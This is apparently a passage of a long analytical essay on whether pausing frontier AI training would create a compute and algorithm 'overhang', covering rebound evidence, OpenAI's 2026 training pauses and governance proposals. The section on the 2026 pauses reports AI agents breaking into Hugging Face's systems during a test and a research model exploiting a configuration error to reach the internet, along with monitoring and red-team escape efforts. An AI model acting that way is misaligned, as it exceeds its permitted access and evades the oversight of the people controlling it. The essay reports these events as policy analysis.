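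Two other graphs showed the slow and then fast progress that an overhang would produce, but nothing external had held either technology back. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then quickly returned to its trend because one new generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, while most earlier ones had needed only one. Record energies in particle accelerators rose slowly as each design neared its limits, and quickly when physicists found a better design.

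Alcohol in the United States is a closer match on policy, because Prohibition banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Heninger couldn't find comparable production costs from before and after Prohibition, so he used consumption, which was lower afterward. This is weak evidence, because drinkers had less money in 1933 and 13 years of Prohibition may have changed their habits.

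Heninger's last example concerns expectations about the cost of building American nuclear reactors, which fell during the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. People who want looser rules predict that costs could fall about tenfold. Heninger says that if they expected a full rebound, they would extend the 1960s trend to the present and predict a millionfold fall. One reader answered that the price of materials alone rules that out. The reader expected looser rules to bring slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then faster growth. Nobody can test this prediction of a delayed, partial catch-up while the rules remain.

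### How much an empty search can show

The strength of the evidence from a search through hundreds of graphs depends on how many of them show a technology that stopped for outside reasons while its inputs improved. If there were 156 such technologies and none had rebounded, one could be 95 percent confident that rebounds follow fewer than about 2 percent of such pauses. With only three, the rate could be as high as 63 percent at the same confidence level.

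Heninger doesn't report this number. He says many series have pauses followed by similar or slower growth, which counts against rebounds if outside events caused those pauses. Among the cases he describes in detail, though, only the land speed record has both an outside interruption that clearly ended and good data on what came next, and progress did speed up afterward. He also began by looking for series that returned fully to trend, so he could easily have missed partial rebounds. His survey is decent evidence that dramatic rebounds are rare across technology in general, but much weaker evidence of how often they follow the conditions that the overhang objection describes.

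Another reader thought AI might differ from most technologies. In most fields the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, so little potential progress builds up during a pause. More would build up in AI if its bottleneck is compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not frontier training continues. The land speed record supports this view because it depended mostly on jet engines, which other people were developing for other reasons. Racing cars made up almost none of the market for those engines, so stopping work on the cars could not have slowed engine development. A narrow cap on training would similarly leave other demand to drive the development of AI chips.

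Readers proposed another case, the naval treaties between the world wars. The Washington treaty limited the great powers' battleships from 1922 until the system broke down in 1936. Aircraft kept improving throughout. One reader counted American aircraft carriers, giving small escort carriers less weight, and found that the carrier fleet grew more than eightfold between the start of the Second World War and 1945.

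Heninger found tonnage figures that seemed to show a rebound for the US navy, perhaps for Italy's, and for no other great power's. A specialist in naval history persuaded him not to trust the figures, which were wrong by a factor of ten in places. The specialist also argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that in peacetime it wouldn't have had more than 30 large ones by 1945, with or without the treaties. The specialist seems right about the size of the fleet, but the reader's point about aircraft still holds, since the carriers of 1945 were so useful partly because aircraft designers had never stopped working.

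Heninger's explanations for the lack of rebounds may be more useful than his count of cases. One is that bans rarely end completely, and his example is recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists combine from different organisms. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to all such experiments. The following year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still stricter than before the halt. The 1974 halt is probably the closest precedent for a safety pause in AI, but Heninger uses it to show that restrictions persist and doesn't measure how fast the research moved afterwards.

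He also cites a 2023 preprint by Zach Freitas-Groff on policies that narrowly won state referendums. About 40 percent were still in force a century later, but most of the others had ended within a few decades, so this evidence supports permanence less than Heninger suggests.

Hype is his other main explanation. New technologies often lose money and survive on investors' expectations, which a ban would lower. Investors could return quickly when the ban ended, but engineers who had changed careers would take longer, and students would have chosen other subjects. This described AI better in 2023 than in 2026. Companies with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue could keep most of their engineers through a pause of a year or two by having them work on products. A much longer pause, or one that also hurt sales of existing models, might still lead many of them to leave the field.

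Heninger concludes that a rebound is plausible and worth worrying about, but he thinks AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one.

### Chess programs on old computers

One of Heninger's critics thought arguing about jet cars was unnecessary because computing has its own examples of overhang, such as chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong contributor hippke asked how small a computer could have beaten him with better software.

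hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, which works mainly by searching through possible moves. A slower computer examines fewer positions in the same thinking time, so hippke limited the number of positions and had the program play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs. The results gave a rating for each speed on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength.

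On 2019 hardware the program rated about 3,400. When slowed to 68 million instructions per second, it rated 2,850, which was Kasparov's level. An ordinary 1994 desktop computer with an Intel 486 chip ran at 70 million. With modern software, a home computer could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did. According to hippke, the largest gap between old and new programs was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

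This figure is rough, partly because hippke kept the computer's memory constant, which favors old machines. Leela Chess Zero, a program based on a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old machine. Today's AI also runs on neural networks, so the same savings may not apply to it. Another reader suspected that much of the progress since Deep Blue came from small tricks specific to chess.

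Software has made this much difference outside chess too. Gwern, a writer on AI and computing, lists a 2020 study by Fichte and colleagues of programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In the study, new software on old hardware beat old software on new hardware, and software accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement since 2000.

The chess result shows that existing machines can have a great deal of unused potential, but not that anyone could have exploited it quickly. Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, about two decades after Deep Blue's match, so programmers' gain of two to three orders of magnitude averaged about 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. The best estimate for language models is 3.5-fold a year. Chess was also the older kind of overhang, in which the hardware exists before anyone has written the software to make full use of it. After a pause,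 labs could jump only as far as the methods they had already found would take them.

Chess illustrates how programs could improve under a cap on compute and then jump in strength when the cap ends. If a law had frozen chess computers at the level of the 1994 desktop for 25 years while programmers kept working, the programs would still have reached the world champion's level. As soon as the law ended, the same program could have moved to a machine about 1,400 times as fast, which would have raised its rating by about 550 points. Its expected score against the same program on the old machine would have been about 96 percent.

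That sudden jump would support the overhang objection. But the gains shrink at high speeds. When hippke repeated the experiment in 2021, a fast machine lost only 14 points when its thinking time was halved, while a very slow machine lost far more. Most of the jump in the imaginary case would come from the first few increases in speed, so raising the limit gradually would help only if the early steps were small. Whitfill and his colleagues saw a hint of similar flattening in the largest language models they studied.

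### The language-model boom

The growth of language models since 2020 is the largest recent case of people putting accumulated inputs to use. Developers had held back because they didn't believe much larger models would be worth the money, not because of any rule.

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, its predecessor from the year before. Gwern writes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most readers of the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 thought this was a huge waste for moderately better scores. By contrast, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones suggested in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) that the world might already be able to build AI that would transform the economy, without anyone having noticed. He expected GPT-3 to prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

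He also thought spending could increase a thousandfold, because AI might create companies worth $100 trillion or governments might take over. He pointed out that the Apollo programme took a share of the American economy that would be worth about $1 trillion today. If models at that scale still didn't rival people, he expected progress to slow to a pace set by falling chip prices. Gloor later based his distinction between the ramp-up and what follows on the same idea.

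Nine months after the post, nobody had announced a project with close to a hundred times the compute of GPT-3, and Jones called his own post shrill. He was right about the direction, though, as frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years and a thousandfold increase a little over four. This growth rate is only modestly faster than the longer trend for notable AI models since 2010.

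Using up the surplus of hardware took years because investors had to be convinced at each step and the chip industry, which had grown up serving games and other computing, had to shift production towards AI. Once it had, demand exceeded supply in 2023 and again in 2026. This counts against the idea that a large stock of inputs automatically produces an overnight jump in capabilities.

GPT-3 is the best evidence for the overhang objection. OpenAI increased the size of its largest model about a hundredfold in about a year, because earlier models had been cheap enough to leave plenty of room to scale up. Labs today have much less room, since another hundredfold increase would occupy even the largest data centre for years.

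After a pause, however, labs wouldn't need to persuade anyone that larger models are worth building, or wait for the chip industry to change direction. Those were the two slowest parts of the boom, so the same growth in compute would probably take less time than it did then, unless the pause had also stopped construction.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI also stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet tools inside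 its research systems, then reviewed the stopped jobs one at a time.

Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

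For a few weeks, OpenAI did something like what a narrow cap would require, holding back its largest run while letting most other research continue. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level in mid-August since the company began counting in January 2025. This fits the premise that methods keep improving while the largest runs are on hold. But the rise probably came more from AI agents, which had taken over much of researchers' troubleshooting, than from the chips the pause freed. The count also doesn't show what the experiments found.

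OpenAI restarted under new restrictions. It now monitors the reasoning and actions of its strongest models during training with tools, and estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. Stronger isolation between systems also delayed research. This matches Heninger's observation that restrictions often outlive the ban that introduced them. A lab that restarts under stricter rules has less compute for catching up, although a 20 percent overhead on part of its work is small next to the several-fold yearly growth in compute.

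In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the safeguards added after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws.

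The September pause ended after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, and it now bars internet access during the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is some evidence that a lab can make quick progress on safety work with existing models when it pauses to do it. But the evidence concerns security, which is easier to test than whether a model has the goals its developers intended. METR and Redwood Research, testing organisations that had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, said they hadn't verified its fixes.

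Anthropic took a different position in August, saying that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of the month, it said it had nonetheless stopped some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### Whether later models returned to trend

Epoch AI's capability index is the natural place to look for a rebound, since the best score on it has been rising steadily. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released just after the August pause, scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI didn't fall behind, but it was already testing Astra in early August, so most of the model's training had probably happened before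 the pause.

The first score clearly above trend came from another company. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, more than the trend before Astra would have predicted. A rebound from the summer's pauses should have appeared at OpenAI, which had stopped more of its work. Anthropic may simply have built a better model than the trend implied. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, six days after Epoch's newsletter, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

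A score for that model wouldn't settle much, because the expected effect is too small to detect. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress amount to about half a point, and OpenAI's two pauses, 25 days in total, to about one point. The same model's score can change by more than that between editions of the index. Fable 5.1 had 164 in Lee's comparison and 166 in the October newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also describes a change in Epoch's statistical method for the index, so scores from different dates may not be comparable.

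A more direct measure may become available. In November, thezvi reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how well its models predict text after pre-training, the stage before reinforcement learning, and has proposed this as a way to track the pace of development. If every lab published such a series, a return to the old curve after a long pause would be easy to see. These data would be less useful for the pauses of 2026, which mainly affected reinforcement learning.

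The backlog from such short pauses is also small. If chips and algorithms together improve 8.8-fold a year, the effective compute a lab can use grows about 9 percent in two weeks and 77-fold in two years. A few weeks are too short for the changes Heninger expects to prevent a rebound. Chipmakers had no time to cut production, investors and engineers had no reason to leave, and OpenAI itself chose when to start again. A pause of years would give all of these time to change, which could make the rebound smaller or larger than the stored compute suggests.

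## Rules that would limit what accumulates

If labs stopped frontier training for a year while chips and methods kept improving at their recent rates, they could restart with almost nine times their previous effective compute. Many supporters of a slowdown answer this overhang objection by saying that governments could regulate chips and methods too. Existing proposals differ in which of the two they would limit, and several would still leave a lot of computing power ready to switch to training when the rules ended.

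### An agreement that covers training, chips and research

The broadest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), published by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI wants the halt because it thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods (*Summary*, 2026).

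The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely. The limit is far below today's frontier. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that much compute, and even the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the limit, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

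To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would check that monitored data centres run existing models instead of training new ones. Elsewhere, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together, about $500,000 worth in 2025. At 30 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 24 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and more than six years to reach 10^24. Unmonitored clusters within this limit therefore couldn't do much training with today's methods.

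Labs could do more within the legal limit by using better methods, so the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. On that trend, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24, the legal limit, in less than six years. A model at the limit today would need only 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring runs of that size. Eventually consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't want anyone to monitor those.

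Progress also comes in sudden jumps that the average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress. Another invention like that, or an approach to AI that needs far less compute than today's, could undermine a limit on training with little warning.

If the research restrictions worked, labs would accumulate chips but few new methods. The draft lets companies keep their chips and buy more, provided governments know where they are. At the growth rates used earlier, five years of chip purchases without any work on algorithms would multiply a lab's hardware about 98-fold, equal to about 20 months of ordinary progress. If the rules collapsed in the first months, the jump would be smaller. Labs could quickly repeat runs far above the limit, but they would mostly be rebuilding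 existing models.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version that would decommission the chips and the factories that supply them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. They chose the milder version because it keeps existing AI in use and is more politically acceptable, though they concede it may not strike the best balance. The overhang objection raises the same choice, since the chips that would let a country break out quickly would also let labs catch up quickly.

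The restrictions would last until, for example, alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project was ready to continue development with due caution. The accumulated chips would then go to that project and not, as in the objection, to competing labs. But the team acknowledges that the agreement might fail before then, and an early failure would release the chips to everyone.

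The team acknowledges that the agreement would have drawbacks. The world would forgo benefits from stronger AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. The team says the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and proposes starting with smaller steps such as transparency between countries.

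### Why chips are easier to monitor than ideas

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, examines the same difficulty in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint". He thinks a more coordinated civilisation would slow down for several years before building superintelligence. He sees compute as the best source of leverage, because the most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Frontier training also needs large data centres that draw a lot of power, which other governments can look for.

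A better algorithm doesn't need a special factory or a large power supply. Carlsmith points out that the United States might be confident that China was building no new data centres but still not know whether a secret team was working on algorithms. Using the same estimate of algorithmic progress as MIRI's team, he calculates that a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match it in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow if fewer people work on AI with less compute for experiments, although AI systems doing research might speed it up again.

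Under the MIRI draft, monitoring chips would also help detect forbidden research. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, for instance from a published list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think monitoring research is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it.

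If researchers account for around two fifths of algorithmic progress, as the figures for OpenAI suggested, much of that progress would continue unless research were also banned, even if most chips could only run existing models. A team that couldn't test its ideas at scale would still have a list of them to try when the rules ended.

One objection to banning research is the power needed to enforce the ban. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident no illicit project existed anywhere would take much more frightening surveillance than governing chips would. He is more hopeful about enforcement inside one country, because governments already ban some research on chemical and biological weapons fairly successfully. MIRI's team agrees that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but thinks the alternative is worse.

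A ban would also slow safety research, which uses many of the same methods and needs models to study. Carlsmith regards alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, as the main reason to slow down at all. Scher and colleagues doubt that early automated researchers would be both trustworthy and capable enough to solve the hard problems. If they are right, the restrictions would do little harm to safety. But if Carlsmith is right, a ban strict enough to keep new methods from accumulating might also produce little new safety knowledge, and the pause would achieve less.

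He concludes that a large coalition could probably enforce limits on compute for a few years and perhaps a fair amount longer, but that algorithmic progress is a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to pauses lasting decades. A pause of a few years is a more modest aim than MIRI's, and it would leave a smaller backlog of chips because the stock grows with every year of the pause.

### Rules that redirect chips to other work

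The four options in the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States leave most chips running but change what companies may do with them. The table lists the plan's example settings for each option and what a lab could use immediately if that rule suddenly ended.

| Rule | Example setting | What auditors check | What a lab could use at once if the rule ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute trains or improves models | All its chips, including those bought during the pause |
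| Minimum shares | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety research | How companies classify their work, and whether they publish it | Chips moved back from customers and safety research |
| Lag on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models take part in research | Newer models as research assistants |
| Risk threshold | For example, at most 1 percent existential risk a month per company | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Whatever the assessors had held back |

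The authors think the government could order the pause with almost no preparation, and they mean it as a stopgap until a better rule is ready. Companies would earn revenue during the pause. A lab might generate training data just before the pause to use later, and its engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. Both would add a little to the backlog.

In the example, the minimum shares would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. Companies could try to get around the rule through their customers, for instance by having an outside firm generate training data and sell it back. The plan would therefore bar them from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, so the plan makes companies publish the code and results of the work they count as safety research. A company that passed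 off capability research as safety research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The plan would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

If this research were published, every lab would learn of any useful methods it produced. That would discourage companies from building up a secret algorithmic overhang, but it would also give lagging labs the same methods as the leaders.

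A fixed percentage also loosens as total compute grows. If a lab's total compute quadruples every year, 5 percent of it will equal half of the original total in about 20 months. Ending the rule all at once would still speed up research. A lab that went from 5 percent back to half would have ten times the compute for capability research and, under the square-root relation in Gan's model, would move about three times as fast. The AI Futures Project objects that most of the extra time from fixed shares comes at low levels of capability. It wants that time later, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

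The lag on research models would let companies keep doing large training runs, so hardly any compute would go unused. It would slow the feedback in which each model helps build the next, especially if that feedback were very strong. Ending the rule would give labs assistants that were better by up to nine months of progress. Auditors would have to decide when a model's activity counted as help with AI research, which would be feasible after some practice, according to the paper.

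They expect the risk threshold to work best if governments can run it well. Assessors with the same access as employees would forecast each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a limit. This is the only one of the four rules that would restrain the rush, because a lab with a large backlog could use it only as fast as the assessors thought safe. A company would also have a reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it was ten times less efficient, since that would lower its assessed risk.

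But applying the risk threshold requires judgement. Companies would press assessors to find little risk, a government could use biased assessments against a company it disliked, and the bias would be hard to prove in either case. A limit on near-term risk might also do little to encourage safety research that takes years to produce results. Rules about compute shares are cruder, but cheating on them is easier to prove.

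Gan compared versions of these rules in an illustrative scenario under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a risk ceiling ranged from a 24-point increase to a 74-point decrease, and the effect of a lag on research models from a 12-point increase to a 36-point decrease. The rules that slowed labs late in the growth of capabilities did worst when safety research was unproductive, because the labs then spent more time with dangerous models and learned little. The results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

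The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, also prefers limits on the compute that companies use for their own research and development. He thinks these limits would do less harm than taxes on AI use, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses in training, because they slow algorithmic progress directly. Such a limit would keep methods from accumulating, but chips could still accumulate.

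These domestic rules might be designed to end suddenly. The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. It expects China would need about a year to reach that point if American progress halted. This would be the kind of sudden reversal that people who raise the overhang objection fear, although only about a year's worth of chips would have accumulated. Labs would restart capability research under competitive pressure, when they would have the least reason to scale up in careful steps.

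### Plan A and the compute left when an agreement ends

An international agreement could last much longer. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the same authors, had already proposed one, a global effort to control the pace of AI, as part of a broader package. They warn that such an agreement would produce more "dry tinder", meaning compute that nobody uses for capability research, and that this could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement broke down. So people who want to slow AI down accept the overhang objection's premise about compute.

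Plan A proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which countries would arrange for the compute to be at risk if the deal collapsed, so that neither side could use it to race. Carlsmith mentions a similar possibility, in which countries deliberately build approved data centres where others could attack them. If this worked, the compute overhang would shrink just when it would otherwise become dangerous. The drawback is that hospitals, companies and everyone else who relied on those data centres would lose their AI services too, and an attack could start a wider conflict. It is also unclear whether the threat would work against secret breaches.

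Plan A would also make all AI research public. This would make verification easier and weaken the incentive to do capability research, since competitors would get the results for free. Methods that researchers had already found would remain available, and if the agreement ended, every participant would start with the same methods.

Another measure is to modify chips so that they can run models but not train them. A lab couldn't train on these chips until someone undid the modification, so the stock available for training would be smaller than the total number of chips. The AI Futures Project wants countries to develop this technology in advance. Without it, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips to convince each other that nobody was training. A hurried agreement would therefore leave more hardware idle than one they had prepared for.

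Limiting chip production would address the stock of chips more directly. MIRI's team decided against closing the supply chain, and the AI Futures Project lists compute supply as a possible target but leaves it out of its four main options. Both choices are understandable, because a production limit would hurt everyone who uses AI chips for ordinary work. But without such a limit, most of these plans would leave chips behind if they failed, and they depend on controlling how labs use those chips afterwards.

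### Lifting a limit gradually

The jump that AI Impacts describes happens only if a limit ends suddenly, and a government that stays in control can choose how quickly to let developers use the accumulated compute and algorithms.

Suppose a cap holds training runs at their present size for two years while labs' hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, to about 6.3 times its starting level. If the government then raises the cap fivefold a year, the rate at which frontier runs were growing before, labs can put all the accumulated hardware to use in about 2.6 years, and their runs never grow faster than they did before the cap. If the government raises the cap threefold a year, this takes about ten years. Once labs are using all their hardware, chip supply limits the size of their runs and the cap no longer matters.

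Labs could still use better algorithms in training runs that stay under the cap. At the measured rate, two years of algorithmic progress would multiply effective compute about 12-fold, and models of the permitted size would improve throughout. The 77-fold gain estimated earlier for a two-year halt to frontier training would then split into a gradual 12-fold part and a sudden 6.3-fold part from hardware. Carlsmith suggests that compute limits could tighten over time to offset better algorithms. This would hold capability back more effectively, but algorithmic gains would then accumulate too, so a regulator has to choose between allowing some progress and building up a larger backlog to be released later.

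Lifting the limits gradually requires keeping the rule in force for years after people have agreed to relax it. Labs would be barred from using hardware available to them, and a rival's progress or a change of government could end the schedule early. Inspections would also have to continue, so there would still be enforcement costs after the pause.

Carlsmith would tie each increase to evidence of safety rather than to the calendar. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. He prefers something like the responsible scaling policies that AI companies have adopted, which require developers to meet safety standards again at each new level of capability. If a lab had to meet them before every large step, a stock of spare chips would matter much less.

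Within one country, a regulator could check those standards much as the US aviation authority certifies planes it doesn't build. This would be harder for an international body. To show that its next model was safe, an American lab might have to reveal its methods to officials, some of them Chinese citizens, and the American government would expect the methods to leak. Any secret project could then use them. Carlsmith sees no easy way around this, other than sharing the methods openly or finding a more neutral form of evaluation. So a scheme for lifting limits carefully could spread the algorithms that the agreement was meant to restrict.

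People also disagree about how strict the standards should be. MIRI's conditions could take decades to meet. Carlsmith objects that waiting has dangers of its own, since people keep dying and other catastrophes remain possible. He assumes that about 0.75 percent of people die each year and that the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1 percent a year. On simple models, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The best time to lift a limit would be when progress on safety slowed, even if some risk remained.

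### Restarting at the original pace

A regulator could also end a pause without a rush by limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research. Gan works out how large the share should be. In his scenario, a lab at full speed gives half its compute to capability research, and its total compute quadruples in a year. If it starts a year late, an eighth of the new total is as much as half of the old one:

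1/8 × 4K = 1/2 × K

Here K is the lab's total compute at the start. Because compute keeps growing at the same rate, an eighth of the total is also enough at every later stage, and the lab reaches each level of capability exactly 12 months later than it originally would have. Compute doubles every six months, so for a delay of τ months the lab needs a share of 50 percent × 2^(−τ/6).

Gan calls this a replay, and it shows how much of the catch-up growth in his model comes from the lab's choice of how to allocate its compute. In the case described earlier, the lab went back to using half its compute for capability research and restarted at twice its old pace. A lab with the same stock of chips that uses only an eighth for capability research doesn't speed up at all, and it can use the other seven eighths for safety research or customers.

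With a replay, the risk also no longer depends on whether danger rises faster than speed. With no gain in safety knowledge, a 12-month pause followed by a rush left a risk of 77.7 percent if danger rises faster than speed and 70.3 percent if it doesn't. A replay gives about 75.7 percent either way, because the lab passes each level at the original pace and waiting adds only a small risk. A regulator who didn't know which assumption was right could require a replay to avoid the 77.7 percent risk, but would give up the chance of the 70.3 percent risk.

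The larger benefit comes from what the lab learns. In the version Gan analyses most closely, the lab spends the first 12 months with all its compute on safety research. It then makes the same capability gains with an eighth of its compute on capability research and the rest on safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, from 75 percent at full speed.

Those two figures rest on different assumptions about the productivity of safety research, meaning how much each month of research lowers later hazard. The 75 percent uses Gan's main estimate. The 8 percent uses 0.69 of that estimate, the lowest productivity at which the lab could complete the replay without breaking Gan's monthly limit on hazard. At the main estimate, the replay leaves a risk of 2 percent, compared with 75 percent for development at full speed. At the lower productivity, the replay leaves a risk of 8 percent,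 and Gan's formulas imply a risk of about 88 percent at full speed. Both comparisons favour the replay even more than the headline figures do.

The estimate of productivity rests on much weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a good safety regime could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent, which he treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. This implies that a month of research with the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He also assumes diminishing returns, with learning only about 2.7 times as fast when all the compute goes to safety research. Nobody has measured either number. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the main estimate, no rule could meet both Gan's limit on hazard and a maximum delay of one year.

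The result also depends on knowledge from early models still applying to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value over the climb, the replay would stay within the limit only if research were more productive than in the main estimate. Belrose would expect some loss, since she thinks researchers learn mostly from each new generation of models. Gan finds that if safety research becomes three times as productive over the climb and half the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start a 12-month pause is about month nine instead of the beginning.

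The extra safety leaves customers with no service until the climb ends in month 30, so they lose the whole value of the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13 percent, because in the scenario compute and the quality of AI grow so quickly that most of the value comes later. A company that depends on sales would struggle to survive such a gap without outside money.

A smaller loss is possible if safety research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate. The lab spends 7.5 months on safety alone, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, about 40 percent to safety and about 39 percent to customers. The loss falls to 4.1 percent of five years' services, though customers still lose about half of the first two years' value. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent.

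Better algorithms would make the share harder to set. Gan's lab resumes with the methods it had when it stopped, so the regulator only needs to know how much compute the lab has. If the lab's methods instead improved 3.5-fold during the year, a true replay would need less than 4 percent of its compute rather than an eighth. Auditors can count chips, but to set the share they would also have to know how much the lab's unpublished methods had improved.

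## Rivals who keep going and agreements that break

A regulator can make its own country's labs restart at their old pace, but not labs abroad. If American labs paused and Chinese labs didn't, chips would still pile up in the United States, but American officials would have a reason to welcome them, because their labs could use the stock to speed up quickly if a Chinese lab came close. Chinese labs would also lose a steady supply of stronger American models and newer American methods to learn from.

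### How much Chinese labs learn from American ones

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk analyzed what Chinese labs would do if the United States slowed down. It estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't learn from American work.

The estimate of six to seven months is based on measurement. On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American labs often keep their best models in-house for a while, and Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author would therefore add about two months to estimate the true lead.

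The 13 to 14 months are an inference from compute. IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, and that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The growth rates given earlier imply a similar lead, since effective compute that grows 17.5-fold a year grows 16-fold in just under 12 months. IFP then estimates, from scarce evidence, that Chinese labs recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The remaining gap is close to the measured one, though two rough estimates can agree by luck.

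ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs gain somewhat more than this, because distillation is only one way to follow closely. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. Just knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

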